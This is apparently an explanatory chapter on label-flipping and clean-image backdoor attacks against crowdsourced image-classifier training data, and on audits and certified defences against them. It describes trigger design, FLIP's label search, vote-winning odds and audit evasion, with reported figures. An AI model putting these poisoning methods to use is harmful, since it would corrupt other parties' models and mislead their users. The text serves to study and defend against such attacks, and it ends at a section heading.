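A company can detect all this damage only if its test labels are right. Suppose the crowd also labelled the 10,000 test images, and the attackers relabelled 12 of the 20 night hydrants among them as background. The next table compares a classifier trained on honest labels with a poisoned one that misses every night hydrant.

| Measurement | With correct test labels | With the crowd's test labels |
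|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, honest classifier | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| Overall accuracy, poisoned classifier | 94.8% | 94.9% |
| Hydrants recognised, honest classifier | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Hydrants recognised, poisoned classifier | 85.5% | 91.0% |

When scored against the crowd's labels, the two classifiers have almost the same overall accuracy. Before rounding, the poisoned one is slightly ahead, because it classifies the 12 night hydrants as background and is marked correct, while the clean one recognises them and is marked wrong. A company choosing between the two on overall accuracy would therefore pick the poisoned one.

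The share of hydrants recognised still falls, but by about 4 points instead of nearly 10. The company could find the cause by testing night hydrants separately, since the poisoned classifier misses all eight that still have the right label. If the attackers had relabelled all 20 night hydrants, that test would not work, because the 180 hydrants still labelled correctly would all be daytime ones. The poisoned classifier would recognise 95% of them.

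Accidental errors in test labels are common, but they don't favour a poisoned model in this way. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimates that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. Correcting them did not change the models' ranking. The attackers' errors are different because the same false pattern appears in both the training and test labels.

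False labels can make a task look easier than it is. Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, designed an attack that picks false labels a model will find easy to fit. A model trained on them scores well against those same labels and badly on clean data. They used tables of numbers, but a company that took a high score as proof of good labels would make the same mistake with images. The gap shows up only when someone scores the model against labels the attacker did not touch.

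Rolnick and colleagues are confident in noisy training data, but they say experts still need to check test sets. Those experts would have to check the background images too, which include the 12 relabelled night hydrants.

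## Hidden triggers planted through labels alone

A backdoor lets an attacker choose when a model fails by showing it a trigger. For years, researchers assumed that planting a backdoor required access to the training images, which crowd workers do not have.

### Why clean images seemed safe

In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker changes both the picture and the label. To make the company's classifier miss hydrants, the attacker would paste the same small yellow square into some of the hydrant photographs and label those "background", while the other hydrant photographs keep their correct label. Only the square distinguishes the two groups, so the model can lower its loss by treating the square as a sign of background. The attacker can then make the model miss any hydrant by adding the square to the picture.

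If the attacker can change only labels, no training picture contains the square, so the model can't learn to connect it with anything. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes it as "widely believed" that a backdoor is impossible without poisoned images. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) show why in an experiment in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*. They gave one network an ordinary backdoor, then used its answers as labels to train a second network on clean images. The trigger worked on nearly every test image in the first network, but on only 0.2% in the second.

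Two published methods get around this obstacle. An attacker can use something the pictures already contain as the trigger, or search for false labels that affect training the way altered pictures would.

### Objects in the scene as the trigger

The company's crops show one object each, but suppose it also has workers label whole street scenes by listing every object in them. A model trained on such lists learns which objects tend to occur together. AI Singapore's *Clean-image Backdoor*, a plain-language account by the researchers who devised the attack, gives the example of a traffic light and a pedestrian, which make a car more likely but barely raise the chance of a handbag. False labels can teach the model a connection that does not exist in the world.

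*Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) uses a combination of objects as the trigger, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. The attacker finds every training scene that contains all three and makes the same change to each scene's list of labels. Deleting "traffic light" teaches the model to miss traffic lights in such scenes. Adding "truck" makes it report a truck that isn't there, and replacing "car" with "truck" makes it report the car as a truck.

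The attacker has to choose a combination that occurs often enough for the model to learn it, but not so often that the false labels attract attention. Short combinations work better than long ones because many scenes contain only part of a long combination. Those scenes keep their correct labels, so the model learns from them to keep reporting the object.

The team tried to make two network designs, ML-Decoder and ML-GCN, fail to detect an object in photographs from three public collections. Two were editions of Pascal VOC, with about 10,000 and 11,000 photographs in 20 classes, and the third was COCO, with 122,000 photographs in 80 classes.

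| Collection | Trigger | Object deleted | Share of training images changed | Success, ML-Decoder | Success, ML-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | Person, car | Car | 5% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| VOC 2012 | Person, car | Car | 5% | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| COCO | Person, car, traffic light | Traffic light | 1.5% | 89.1% | 96.1% |

These rates count only test images in which a model trained on unpoisoned labels detected the object. The highest rate at any point in training was 98.2%, on COCO. Mean average precision, a score that combines precision and recall, averaged over all classes, fell by at most 1.5 points.

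An average over 20 or 80 classes can hide serious damage to one of them. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reran the attack on both VOC collections and scored the attacked class separately. Average precision for that class was about 75% on one collection and 73% on the other, while the mean over all classes was above 91%. A company that checked each class would probably have noticed the damage.

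The attacker also has limited control over such a trigger. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* argues that nobody can simply add a combination of objects to an existing picture. On a street, the bigger problem is that people, cars and traffic lights often appear together, so the model would miss traffic lights at busy junctions even with no attacker present. A rarer combination would give more control, but the image collection may contain too few examples of it. Chen, Lou and colleagues had to paste televisions into pictures of cars when they wanted to use that unusual combination as a trigger.

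### Searching for labels that imitate a backdoor

The company's crops have only one label each, so an attacker has no label combinations to exploit. Jha and colleagues designed FLIP ("Flipping Labels to Inject Poison") for collections like this. The attacker picks a trigger, which need not appear in any training image, and software works out which labels to change.

The attacker first uses a private copy of the images to train a model that contains an ordinary backdoor. In the main experiment, on CIFAR-10, the team duplicated all 5,000 truck pictures, added a faint ripple to each duplicate and labelled it "deer". They saved the model's weights at intervals. The attacker uses this model only as a pattern to imitate and never gives it to the victim.

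The software then looks for labels on the clean pictures that would change a model's weights in the same way. It starts from one set of saved weights, *θ*, and takes a single training step on a batch that includes rippled trucks, which gives new weights *θ*′. It goes back to *θ* and takes another step on the same batch, but with the original trucks in place of the rippled ones and with labels that it can adjust. This gives weights *φ*. It adjusts the labels to make

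‖*θ*′ − *φ*‖² / ‖*θ*′ − *θ*‖²

as small as possible. The top of the fraction is the squared distance between the two results, and the bottom is the squared length of the step with the rippled trucks. If the fraction were zero at every step, training on clean pictures with the adjusted labels would reproduce the backdoored model exactly.

During this search a label can be a mixture, such as 70% truck and 30% deer, but a crowd worker has to choose one class. In the last step, the software scores each picture by how strongly its mixture favours a wrong class over the right one, and the attacker flips only the labels with the highest scores.

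After 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels (2%) were flipped, the victim's network classified 99.4% of test images of trucks with the ripple as deer. Its clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.7%, though Jha and colleagues give the loss as 1.8 points in their summary. The whole calculation can take less than an hour on one graphics processor.

The attack's success depends mostly on which pictures are relabelled. When the team instead flipped the labels of 1,000 trucks at random, only 16.2% of rippled trucks were classified as deer. That is slightly below the 20% of trucks they had mislabelled, so it may just be the ordinary effect of memorised false labels that Nakkiran and Bansal observed. Flipping the 1,000 trucks whose pixels most resembled the ripple raised the rate to only 17.9%. Random flips reached 95% only when they covered all 5,000 trucks, which left the network unable to recognise trucks and reduced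 its clean accuracy to 83%.

FLIP worked less well with some networks and triggers, as the next table shows. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are also collections of small pictures, but they have more classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, the attack tried to make models classify tarantulas as American alligators.

| Images | Network | Trigger | Success, 300 flips | Success, 500 flips | Success, 1,500 flips | Clean accuracy lost at 1,500 flips |
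|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | Faint ripple | 54.9% | 87.2% | 99.8% | 2.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | Patches in four corners | 95.3% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 2.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | Three changed pixels | 6.0% | 10.8% | 29.9% | 3.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Faint ripple | 32.2% | 49.0% | 82.4% | 1.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | Faint ripple | 9.2% | 21.4% | 69.5% | 2.6 points |
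| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | Faint ripple | 24.7% | 45.4% | 95.2% | 2.3 points |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | Faint ripple | 29.9% | 35.8% | 95.3% | 2.4 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Faint ripple | 31.6% | 56.0% | 57.0% | 0.7 points |

### When the attacker knows less

In all these tests, the attacker knew the victim's network design and every training picture. Not knowing the design weakened the attack only a little if the labels were planned on a network similar to the victim's. With 1,500 flipped labels, those planned on a ResNet-32 gave 98.0% success on a ResNet-18, higher than labels planned on a ResNet-18 itself.

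A large pretrained network was harder to attack. When the victim retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, an attack planned on a ResNet-32 succeeded 31.1% of the time with 1,000 flipped labels and 40.2% with 1,500. Many companies now build classifiers in roughly this way, so these figures are probably a better guide to the risk than the 99.4%.

The attack weakened more when Jha and colleagues let the attacker see only a random part of CIFAR-10, while the victim trained on all of it.

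| Share of training pictures the attacker knows | Success, 1,000 flips | Success, 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.7% | 21.8% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| 60% | 85.5% | 92.4% |
| 80% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
| 100% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

An attacker who knows a fifth of the pictures does no better than one who flips the labels of randomly chosen trucks. This is probably because a fifth of CIFAR-10 contains only about 1,000 trucks, so an attacker who wants to flip about 1,000 labels has to use nearly all of them.

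Xu and colleagues got worse results with FLIP. They found it highly sensitive to the victim's network design, and across six datasets it often lowered clean accuracy by more than 8 points when it exceeded 50% success. Their test was harder because the trigger had to work on pictures of every class, not just trucks. That does not fully explain the disagreement, since Jha and colleagues also tried triggers on every class of CIFAR-10 and reported 88.9% success with 1,000 flipped labels and a loss of less than 2 points. Xu and colleagues were also comparing FLIP with their own rival attack.

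### The 2026 reproduction

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) independently confirmed the main result. Dey and Islam trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with FLIP's released set of 1,500 flipped labels, 3% of the total. Over three runs, the network classified an average of 99.7% of rippled trucks as deer. They also generated new labels for three other pairs of classes, and the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time for cars classified as trucks, 94.7% for dogs as cats and 94.4% for cats as dogs. A network trained on correct labels already classified 6.1% of rippled dogs as cats, so the backdoor accounts for slightly less of the success on that pair.

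The patch trigger did much worse. Dey and Islam put a patch in one corner and got 32.4% success in a single run, whereas Jha and colleagues had reported 99.9% with patches in all four corners. This does not refute the original figure, because the triggers differ. Jha and colleagues used four corners so that the pattern would survive random cropping, a normal part of training, whereas a single patch can be cropped out.

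A sticker on a hydrant is a small local mark, more like the single patch or the three changed pixels than the ripple, which alters 951 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture by a barely visible amount. To use the ripple, an attacker would have to alter the image after the camera has taken it, or somehow interfere with the lens. Nobody in these studies photographed a real object with a trigger on it.

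### Letting the pictures decide the trigger

FLIP starts with a trigger and finds labels to match it. An attacker can also start with the pictures and choose a feature that some of them already share as the trigger. In an example from *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, every picture taken under cloud is labeled "frog", so the model may learn that clouds mean "frog".

The actual attack used a less visible trigger than clouds, a high weighted sum of the pixels in the bottom-right corner of a picture. The researchers relabelled the 5% of pictures with the highest sums. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 trained on these labels gave the attacker's answer for 89.9% of test pictures that naturally had a high sum, but for only 48.2% of those that the researchers had altered slightly to raise it. The relabelled pictures came from many classes, so no single kind of mislabelling stood out. The researchers warn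 that heavier alteration of the pictures during training, such as cropping, might disrupt the attack.

Xu and colleagues used a generative network to find a better feature. The network learns to produce two versions of a picture that show the same kind of object but otherwise differ as clearly as possible, such as in background colour. A second network then finds the training pictures that most resemble one of the two versions, and the attacker relabels those. On CIFAR-10, relabelling 0.5% of the pictures outside the target class, or about 225, made the attack succeed 97.9% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. An attacker who could see only a tenth of the training pictures still succeeded 90.3% of the time.

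This attack needs far fewer false labels than FLIP, but the attacker needs software to apply the trigger. To set off the backdoor, the attacker passes a picture and its true class through the generative network and submits the altered picture. That could work against a website that accepts uploads, such as the marketplace with an image filter, but not against a camera filming a street.

### Winning the vote on a thousand particular images

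Jha and colleagues present FLIP as a threat to crowdsourcing and say that colluding workers could easily label a collection maliciously "without being noticed". They did not test this, but changed the finished labels directly, as did Dey and Islam, and Xu and colleagues. Chen, Lou and colleagues assume the attacker is a whole labelling company rather than one of several workers. No published study appears to have tested whether a label-only backdoor survives a vote among several workers per image.

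The company's collection has as many pictures as CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 numbers are easy to apply to it. Flipping 1,000 particular labels takes 3,000 of the 250,000 answers. If workers can choose their images, three accounts could give all 3,000 answers, or 12 accounts if each is limited to 250.

Random assignment makes this far harder. The next table combines the earlier odds of winning a vote of five with FLIP's results.

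| Hostile share of workers | Hostile accounts, with 900 honest ones | False labels won out of 1,000 | FLIP's success with about that many flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9 | Under 6% |
| 20% | 225 | 58 | Under 6% |
| 30% | 386 | 163 | About 12% |
| 40% | 600 | 317 | About 55% |
| 50% | 900 | 500 | About 87% |

The last column overstates how well the attack would work. It uses Jha and colleagues' results for FLIP's highest-scoring flips, but only a random selection of the flips on the attacker's list would survive a vote, and the team found that high-scoring flips work better than random ones. The attacker could add more images to the list, but their scores would be lower.

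Xu and colleagues' attack might survive a vote better because it needs few false labels. They report success after mislabeling as little as 0.1% of the pictures outside the target class, or 45 pictures on CIFAR-10. If 40% of workers were hostile, a list of 225 images would yield about 71 false labels. But the other 154 images would show the same feature with correct labels, which would weaken the connection the attacker wants the model to learn.

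This problem is worse for the object-combination attack. It is the easiest attack for a crowd to carry out, because workers need only follow a simple rule, such as never marking a traffic light in a scene with a person and a car. They don't have to see the collection in advance or run any software. But Chen, Lou and colleagues changed the labels on every scene that contained the trigger. If 30% of workers were hostile and the company took a majority vote of five workers on each object, about 84% of those scenes would keep the correct label, and the model would mostly learn the correct labels.

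An attacker using FLIP also has to know the images before voting on them. A hundred hostile accounts among 1,000 would together see about 41% of the company's collection, but they would have to vote on each image as it appeared, before FLIP could work out which labels to flip. The attacker would therefore need to get the images elsewhere, which is possible if the company took them from a public source. The accounts would then need a way to recognise the images FLIP had selected, perhaps with shared fingerprints like those in Checco and colleagues' plug-in.

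Individual accounts would be as hard to catch as those that lie only about hydrants, but the attack would be easier to spot in the finished labels. Dey and Islam found that, of the 1,500 flips for trucks and deer, 1,297 were on pictures of trucks and 1,209 changed the label to "deer". Roughly one in five pictures labelled "deer" would therefore have shown something else, usually a truck. An employee who scrolled through that class for a minute would notice the errors.

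FLIP relabelled 1,297 trucks, about a quarter of the total. The company has only 1,000 hydrants, so an attacker could not relabel that many. A quarter of the hydrants would be about 260, but nobody has tested whether the attack needs a certain number of false labels or a certain share of the class.

These obstacles disappear if the attacker supplies the finished labels, as a dishonest labelling company would, or if the labels come from a model that someone else has built. Jha and colleagues tested this with a version of FLIP in which the labels are probabilities and the attacker can adjust every one slightly. Its best result on a ResNet-18 was 98.7% success, compared with 82.4% for ordinary flips. A company that replaces its crowd with a downloaded model avoids dishonest workers but loses the protection of majority voting.

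## Finding false labels before training, and limiting what they can do

After the company combines its workers' answers by vote, some false labels may remain. The company can search the finished file of 50,000 labels for ones that look wrong, which is called a label audit. It can also train its classifier in a way that limits the damage a given number of false labels can do. It can do both even if it has thrown away the workers' individual answers.

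### How an audit judges one hydrant

Dey and Islam, who reproduced the FLIP backdoor attack in October 2026, treat an audit as three separate choices. The auditor first picks features, which are numbers that describe each picture so that similar pictures get similar numbers. The auditor then picks a suspicion score to calculate from the features and labels, and a rule for which scores lead to deletion.

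Suppose one of the company's hydrant pictures has the label "bollard". A nearest-neighbour test finds the 20 pictures with the most similar features and calculates what fraction have a different label. If 17 are labelled "hydrant", two "litter bin" and one "bollard", the picture scores 19/20, or 0.95. A simple rule deletes every picture that scores above 0.5, which means that most of its neighbours have a different label.

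Another test compares the picture with the average features of each class. The score is the picture's similarity to the best-matching class minus its similarity to the class on its label. If the hydrant labeled as a bollard has a similarity of 0.80 to the hydrant average and 0.60 to the bollard average, it scores 0.20. A picture that best matches the class on its label scores zero, as more than 90% did in two of Dey and Islam's tests. False labels distort the averages, so Dey and Islam also tried a trimmed version, which drops the 20% of pictures in each class furthest from the class average and recalculates the average.

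Class averages work better for hydrants and bollards than for "background", whose crops have no common appearance. A picture of a postbox correctly labelled "background" may be closer to the litter-bin average than to the background average, in which case the audit would delete it.

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) introduced a method that uses a classifier's probabilities to find false labels. The auditor splits the collection into parts and gets the probabilities for each part from a classifier trained on the others, so that no picture's own label influences its result. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the classifier gives to that class for pictures with that label. If the threshold for "hydrant" is 0.85 and a hydrant labelled "bollard" gets a hydrant probability of 0.90, the method counts it as a probable hydrant with the label "bollard".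 Adding up such cases gives a table that estimates how often each class carries each label. An attack on hydrants would stand out in that table if the classifier still recognised them.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that, on CIFAR-10, the label errors that confident learning flagged did not match those that people recognised.

### Features from a model that never saw the labels

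Several older defences look for false labels in the features of a model trained on the suspect data. Dey and Islam checked whether this is a mistake by using FLIP to change 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels, then running the same tests on features from different models.

In the attack that makes a model classify dogs as cats, the neighbour test scored 0.546 using features from the poisoned model and 0.967 using features from DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images. The score is the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen false label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 0.5.

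The likely explanation is that training moved the mislabelled dogs towards the cats until the false labels fitted. Dey and Islam checked this by training the same kind of network on correct labels, and the neighbour test then scored 0.995. The network can therefore produce excellent features for an audit, but not after it has learned from the labels under suspicion. (A company that had the correct labels would not need the audit, so this was only a check on the explanation.)

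The next table shows average precision, which measures how many of the most suspicious labels are false. Random guessing would score 0.03, because 3% of the labels were false.

| Source of features | Neighbours, truck to deer | Neighbours, dog to cat | Trimmed averages, truck to deer | Trimmed averages, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small version | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
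| DINOv2, larger version | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Same network, correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of test. Another method, which needs less computation, flags pictures on which the poisoned model still has a high loss. To catch 90% of the false labels, it would have deleted 14,382 correctly labelled pictures in the truck-to-deer attack and 29,393 in the dog-to-cat attack. The trimmed-average audit on DINOv2 features would have deleted 69 and 2,082 correctly labelled pictures, respectively.

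This advantage applies only to tests that compare a picture with its label. Activation clustering instead splits each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspect. When Dey and Islam applied it to DINOv2 instead of the poisoned model, its score within the target class fell from 0.903 to 0.122 in the dog-to-cat attack. The poisoned model separated the false cats from the real ones because it had learned the backdoor, which DINOv2 had not.

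### How much of the backdoor survives

To test whether their audit made the retrained model safer, Dey and Islam deleted the suspicious pictures, trained a new network on the rest and checked whether the trigger still worked. They compared their audit with SPECTRE, a 2021 method that Jha and colleagues had recommended as a defense against their own attack. SPECTRE estimates the average and spread of each class's features in the poisoned model, using statistics that a minority of odd pictures cannot easily distort. It then removes the pictures that deviate most.

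| Attack | Defence | Pictures deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Trimmed averages on DINOv2 | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Trimmed averages on DINOv2 | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

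Both defences stopped the attack on trucks and deer, but SPECTRE deleted a fifth of the collection. The audit also brought clean accuracy close to the 92.6% that the network reached with correct labels. On dogs and cats, about a quarter of the attack's effect remained after the audit, although some of the remaining errors were ordinary confusion between the two animals.

SPECTRE was more efficient when Dey and Islam specified which class to search. Given the target class in the dog-to-cat attack, it caught 83% of the false labels but also flagged 1,739 correctly labelled pictures, roughly as good a result as their audit's. A company would know the target class only if it had already discovered part of the attack.

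The audit was also faster. Calculating the DINOv2 features took under five minutes on one graphics processor, and the whole process, including retraining, took 1.08 times as long as training the network once. SPECTRE took twice as long as a single training run because it cannot start until a poisoned model has been trained.

Dey and Islam tested two more pairs, and again about a quarter of the attack survived (24.6% for cars classified as trucks and 24.4% for cats classified as dogs). To explain why trucks and deer were different, they counted the pictures in each source class that could take the false label and still agree with at least half of their neighbours. There were 265 such dogs, 82 cats and 72 cars, but no trucks, so any false label on a truck would disagree with most of its neighbours.

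By the same reasoning, hydrants should be easier to hide among bollards, which some hydrants resemble, than among bicycles. But computing the count requires correct labels, so the company could not use it to screen its own file. The count also didn't predict how much of the attack would survive, which was about the same for 72 cars as for 265 dogs. The count was zero for 29 of the 90 possible pairs in CIFAR-10, and Dey and Islam trained networks for only one of those 29.

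### A better detection score, a less safe model

A company that chooses the audit with the best published detection score may not get the one that best stops an attack. In the dog-to-cat attack, confident learning on DINOv2 features scored 0.959 and trimmed averages scored 0.951. But when each deleted 2,728 pictures, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after confident learning and 25.7% of the time after trimmed averages. For cars and trucks, too, the audit with the higher detection score gave less protection.

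This happens because the score covers all 50,000 labels, while the company deletes only the most suspicious 5% or so. Confident learning ranked false labels above correct ones slightly more often overall, but it put fewer of them near the top. Average precision reflects this difference because it gives more weight to the top of the list. It was 0.35 for confident learning and 0.73 for the other method.

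Average precision can also be misleading, although the evidence for this is weaker. In the dog-to-cat attack, trimming the class averages raised average precision from 0.67 to 0.73, but attack success also rose, from 23.0% to 25.7%. The rise in attack success is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it may be due to chance.

The ranking changed again when the attacker knew about the audit. Dey and Islam gave the attacker the defender's features and scoring code, and restricted it to false labels that would not look suspicious. When the attacker was avoiding the class-average audit, that audit caught 1.4% of the false labels in the dog-to-cat attack, while the neighbour test caught 58.5% of the same labels. The neighbour test was also harder to avoid, since only five false labels could stay below its limit, compared with 579 for class averages.

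Avoiding the audit also weakened the attack. In a related test, the class-average audit deleted 5% of the collection and caught 28.4% of the labels from an attacker who tried to avoid it. The trigger then worked 24.2% of the time, about as often as it did for an ordinary attacker after the audit. The neighbour test caught more of the labels, 45.0%, but attack success fell only to 22.2%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. An attacker who also redesigned the whole attack around the audit might do better, but Dey and Islam did not test that.

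All of these results come from experiments on CIFAR-10 with four pairs of classes, one network design, one working trigger and one number of false labels. DINOv2 is also unusually well suited to CIFAR-10. A simple nearest-neighbour vote using only its features identifies 96.3% of the pictures correctly. Street photographs are probably similar enough to its training images for it to work on them, but it might work poorly on medical scans or satellite images.

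### When most of a class is mislabelled

All the audits described so far use the suspect labels as evidence. They work when correct labels outnumber false ones among similar pictures, and they can do harm when they don't.

Attackers have had 60 of the 100 hydrants photographed at night relabelled as background. If each hydrant's nearest neighbours are all other night hydrants, about 60% of those neighbours are labelled "background". A falsely labelled hydrant therefore scores about 0.4, the share of its neighbours with a different label, while a correctly labelled one scores about 0.6. A company that deletes everything above 0.5 would remove most of the 40 correct labels and keep most of the 60 false ones. The classifier would be more likely to miss night hydrants after the audit than before it.

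Class averages should handle this case better. The hydrant average still comes from 900 daytime hydrants and 40 night ones, all correctly labelled. If a hydrant's features are similar in any light, a mislabelled night hydrant is still closer to the hydrant average than to the background average.

The averages become misleading if attackers mislabel enough of one class. Suppose the company has 2,000 bollards and attackers get 1,500 of them labelled "hydrant". The "hydrant" class now contains 1,000 hydrants and 1,500 bollards, so its average looks more like a bollard than a hydrant. For a rough calculation, assume that all hydrants are identical, all bollards are identical, and the similarity between the two is 0.5. A single mislabelled bollard in an otherwise correctly labelled collection would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.50. With 1,500 of them, each scores only 0.08, which ordinary variation between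 pictures could easily hide.

Trimming makes this worse because the pictures furthest from the false average are the real hydrants. Dropping a fifth of the class removes 500 of them from the calculation, and each mislabelled bollard's score falls to 0.03. Trimming 20% suited Dey and Islam's attacks because false labels made up only about a fifth of the target class. If the attackers relabelled all 2,000 bollards, the file would contain no bollard class to compare them with, so they would look normal.

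A simple count would reveal an attack this large, because the company would not expect 2,500 hydrants and 500 bollards. The night hydrants are the more realistic danger, since 60 labels barely change any total. To find them, the company needs some labels that didn't come from the crowd.

### Starting from verified examples

In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) start with a few pictures that an expert has checked. Their standard set for CIFAR-10 has 22 pictures: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two that the expert has confirmed are poisoned. They get features from a network trained on a separate collection, CIFAR-100, so the poisoned data cannot influence the features.

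SAGE then scores every other picture from 0 to 1. It gives each verified example a weight of exp(*τs*), where *s* is the example's similarity to the picture and *τ* controls how much more the closest examples count. The score is the poisoned examples' share of the total weight, and SAGE deletes any picture that scores 0.5 or more. If *τ* is 13, for example, a picture with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.7 to all 20 clean ones scores 0.57, so SAGE deletes it.

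Han and colleagues tested the method on attacks that alter pictures slightly and leave their labels correct. Against the attacks on CIFAR-10 that used no trigger, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures on average and deleted no more than 2% of the collection. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. Four backdoor attacks were harder to stop, and their success rates fell from 90–94% to 13–46%.

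The clean examples had to cover every class. SAGE wrongly deleted about 180 to 220 pictures when given two clean examples from each class, but about 1,500 to 2,200 when given clean examples chosen at random.

SAGE was not tested on false labels, and its score would not work on them without changes, because it depends on what a picture looks like and not on its label. If the expert confirmed that one picture of a hydrant at night had a false label, SAGE would treat all similar pictures as suspicious, including those correctly labelled "hydrant".

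The company could adapt the idea by having the verified pictures vote on a class name instead, then comparing the winner with the crowd's label. This should suit SAGE's features, which Han and colleagues trained by predicting class names in the same way. At 270 images an hour, an employee could check 22 pictures in about five minutes. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned pictures with correct labels, but anyone who knows what a hydrant looks like can spot one labelled "background". However, the verified set would have to include hydrants at night, and the company might not know that it needed them.

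### Splitting the labels among many models

An audit gives no guarantee, because an attacker may find false labels that the audit misses. A certified defence proves that the model would give the same answer for a particular image even if an attacker changed up to a stated number of training labels. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this by dividing the training labels among many models and taking a vote over their answers.

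The software sorts the images by their pixels, assigns them in turn to separate parts, and trains one model on the labels in each part. Every model can also use features learned from the whole collection without labels. Because the labels affect neither the split nor these features, a false label can affect only one model and its vote.

Suppose the company trains 250 models and shows them a new picture. If 170 answer "hydrant", 60 answer "background" and 20 give other answers, "hydrant" leads by 110 votes. In the worst case, each false label moves one vote from "hydrant" to "background" and cuts the lead by two. After 54 false labels the vote is 116 to 114, and the answer is still "hydrant". After 55 it is a tie. In general, the number of label changes that cannot alter the answer is

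⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the top two classes, *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would not, and the brackets mean rounding down. The answer here is 54 or 55, depending on the tie-break. (With other votes, a third class could be the greater threat if it won ties, so the full rule checks every class.)

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for CIFAR-10 and for a German collection of 39,209 traffic-sign pictures in 43 classes. "Safe label changes" is the number of changed labels at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and covered by the guarantee. The training times are for one graphics processor and exclude the time spent learning the shared features.

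| Collection | Models | Safe label changes | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 25 | 90.9% | 89.1% | 47 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 124 | 90.3% | 86.3% | 1.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% | 5.5 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 25 | 97.1% | 96.4% | 2.3 hours |
| Traffic signs | 400 | 176 | 95.8% | 83.6% | 5.2 hours |

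Using more models gives a stronger guarantee but leaves each model with fewer labels. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 pictures in every class, so each of 250 models gets about 20 per class. The company has only 1,000 hydrants, so each of 250 models would get four, and each of 1,000 models would get one. The vote would probably be less certain about hydrants than about common objects, which would weaken the guarantee for hydrants.

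The table's figures are for a typical test image, and an attacker would choose an unusual one. If 60 false labels on night hydrants fell in 60 different parts and each changed its model's answer, a vote of 170 to 60 would become 110 to 120, and the combined model would miss the hydrant. This worst case is unlikely to happen in full, because an attacker in the crowd must also win the workers' vote on each of those 60 labels.

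*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger does not already fool models trained on honest data. FLIP changed 1,000 or more labels to reach its highest success rates on CIFAR-10, well above the 392 in the table. The defence might still stop such an attack, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

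### Adding random noise to the labels

Another certified defence adds false labels of its own. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) imagine training a classifier many times, each time randomly changing each label with probability *q*. The defence gives the answer that most of these classifiers would give. If nearly all of them agree despite the noise, an attacker who changes a few labels cannot reverse the result.

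For two classes, let *p* be the share of classifiers that give the winning answer. The answer is then safe against *r* label changes as long as

*r* ≤ −ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)) / [2(1 − 2*q*) ln((1 − *q*)/*q*)].

This guarantees little unless the classifiers agree almost totally. With *q* at 10%, 99.9% agreement protects against only one changed label. Protecting against seven requires that at most about five classifiers in a trillion disagree. Nobody could measure that by training classifiers, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use a simple linear classifier whose disagreement they can limit by direct calculation. It works on features learned without the suspect labels. They also derive a tighter version of the formula that roughly doubles the guarantee.

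On CIFAR-10, their classifier was correct and certified on half of the test images for up to 175 label changes, compared with 392 for Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models. Its advantage is that it needs little more computation than an ordinary linear classifier.

The team also tested the defence on 1,800 training pictures of dogs and fish from ImageNet. Without it, 23 or fewer well-chosen false labels could change the model's answer for more than 99% of the test pictures. With it, 81.3% of the test pictures were classified correctly and certified against 23 label changes. Both figures assume that the attacker can choose a different set of labels to change for each test picture.

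### Calculating how many labels an attack really needs

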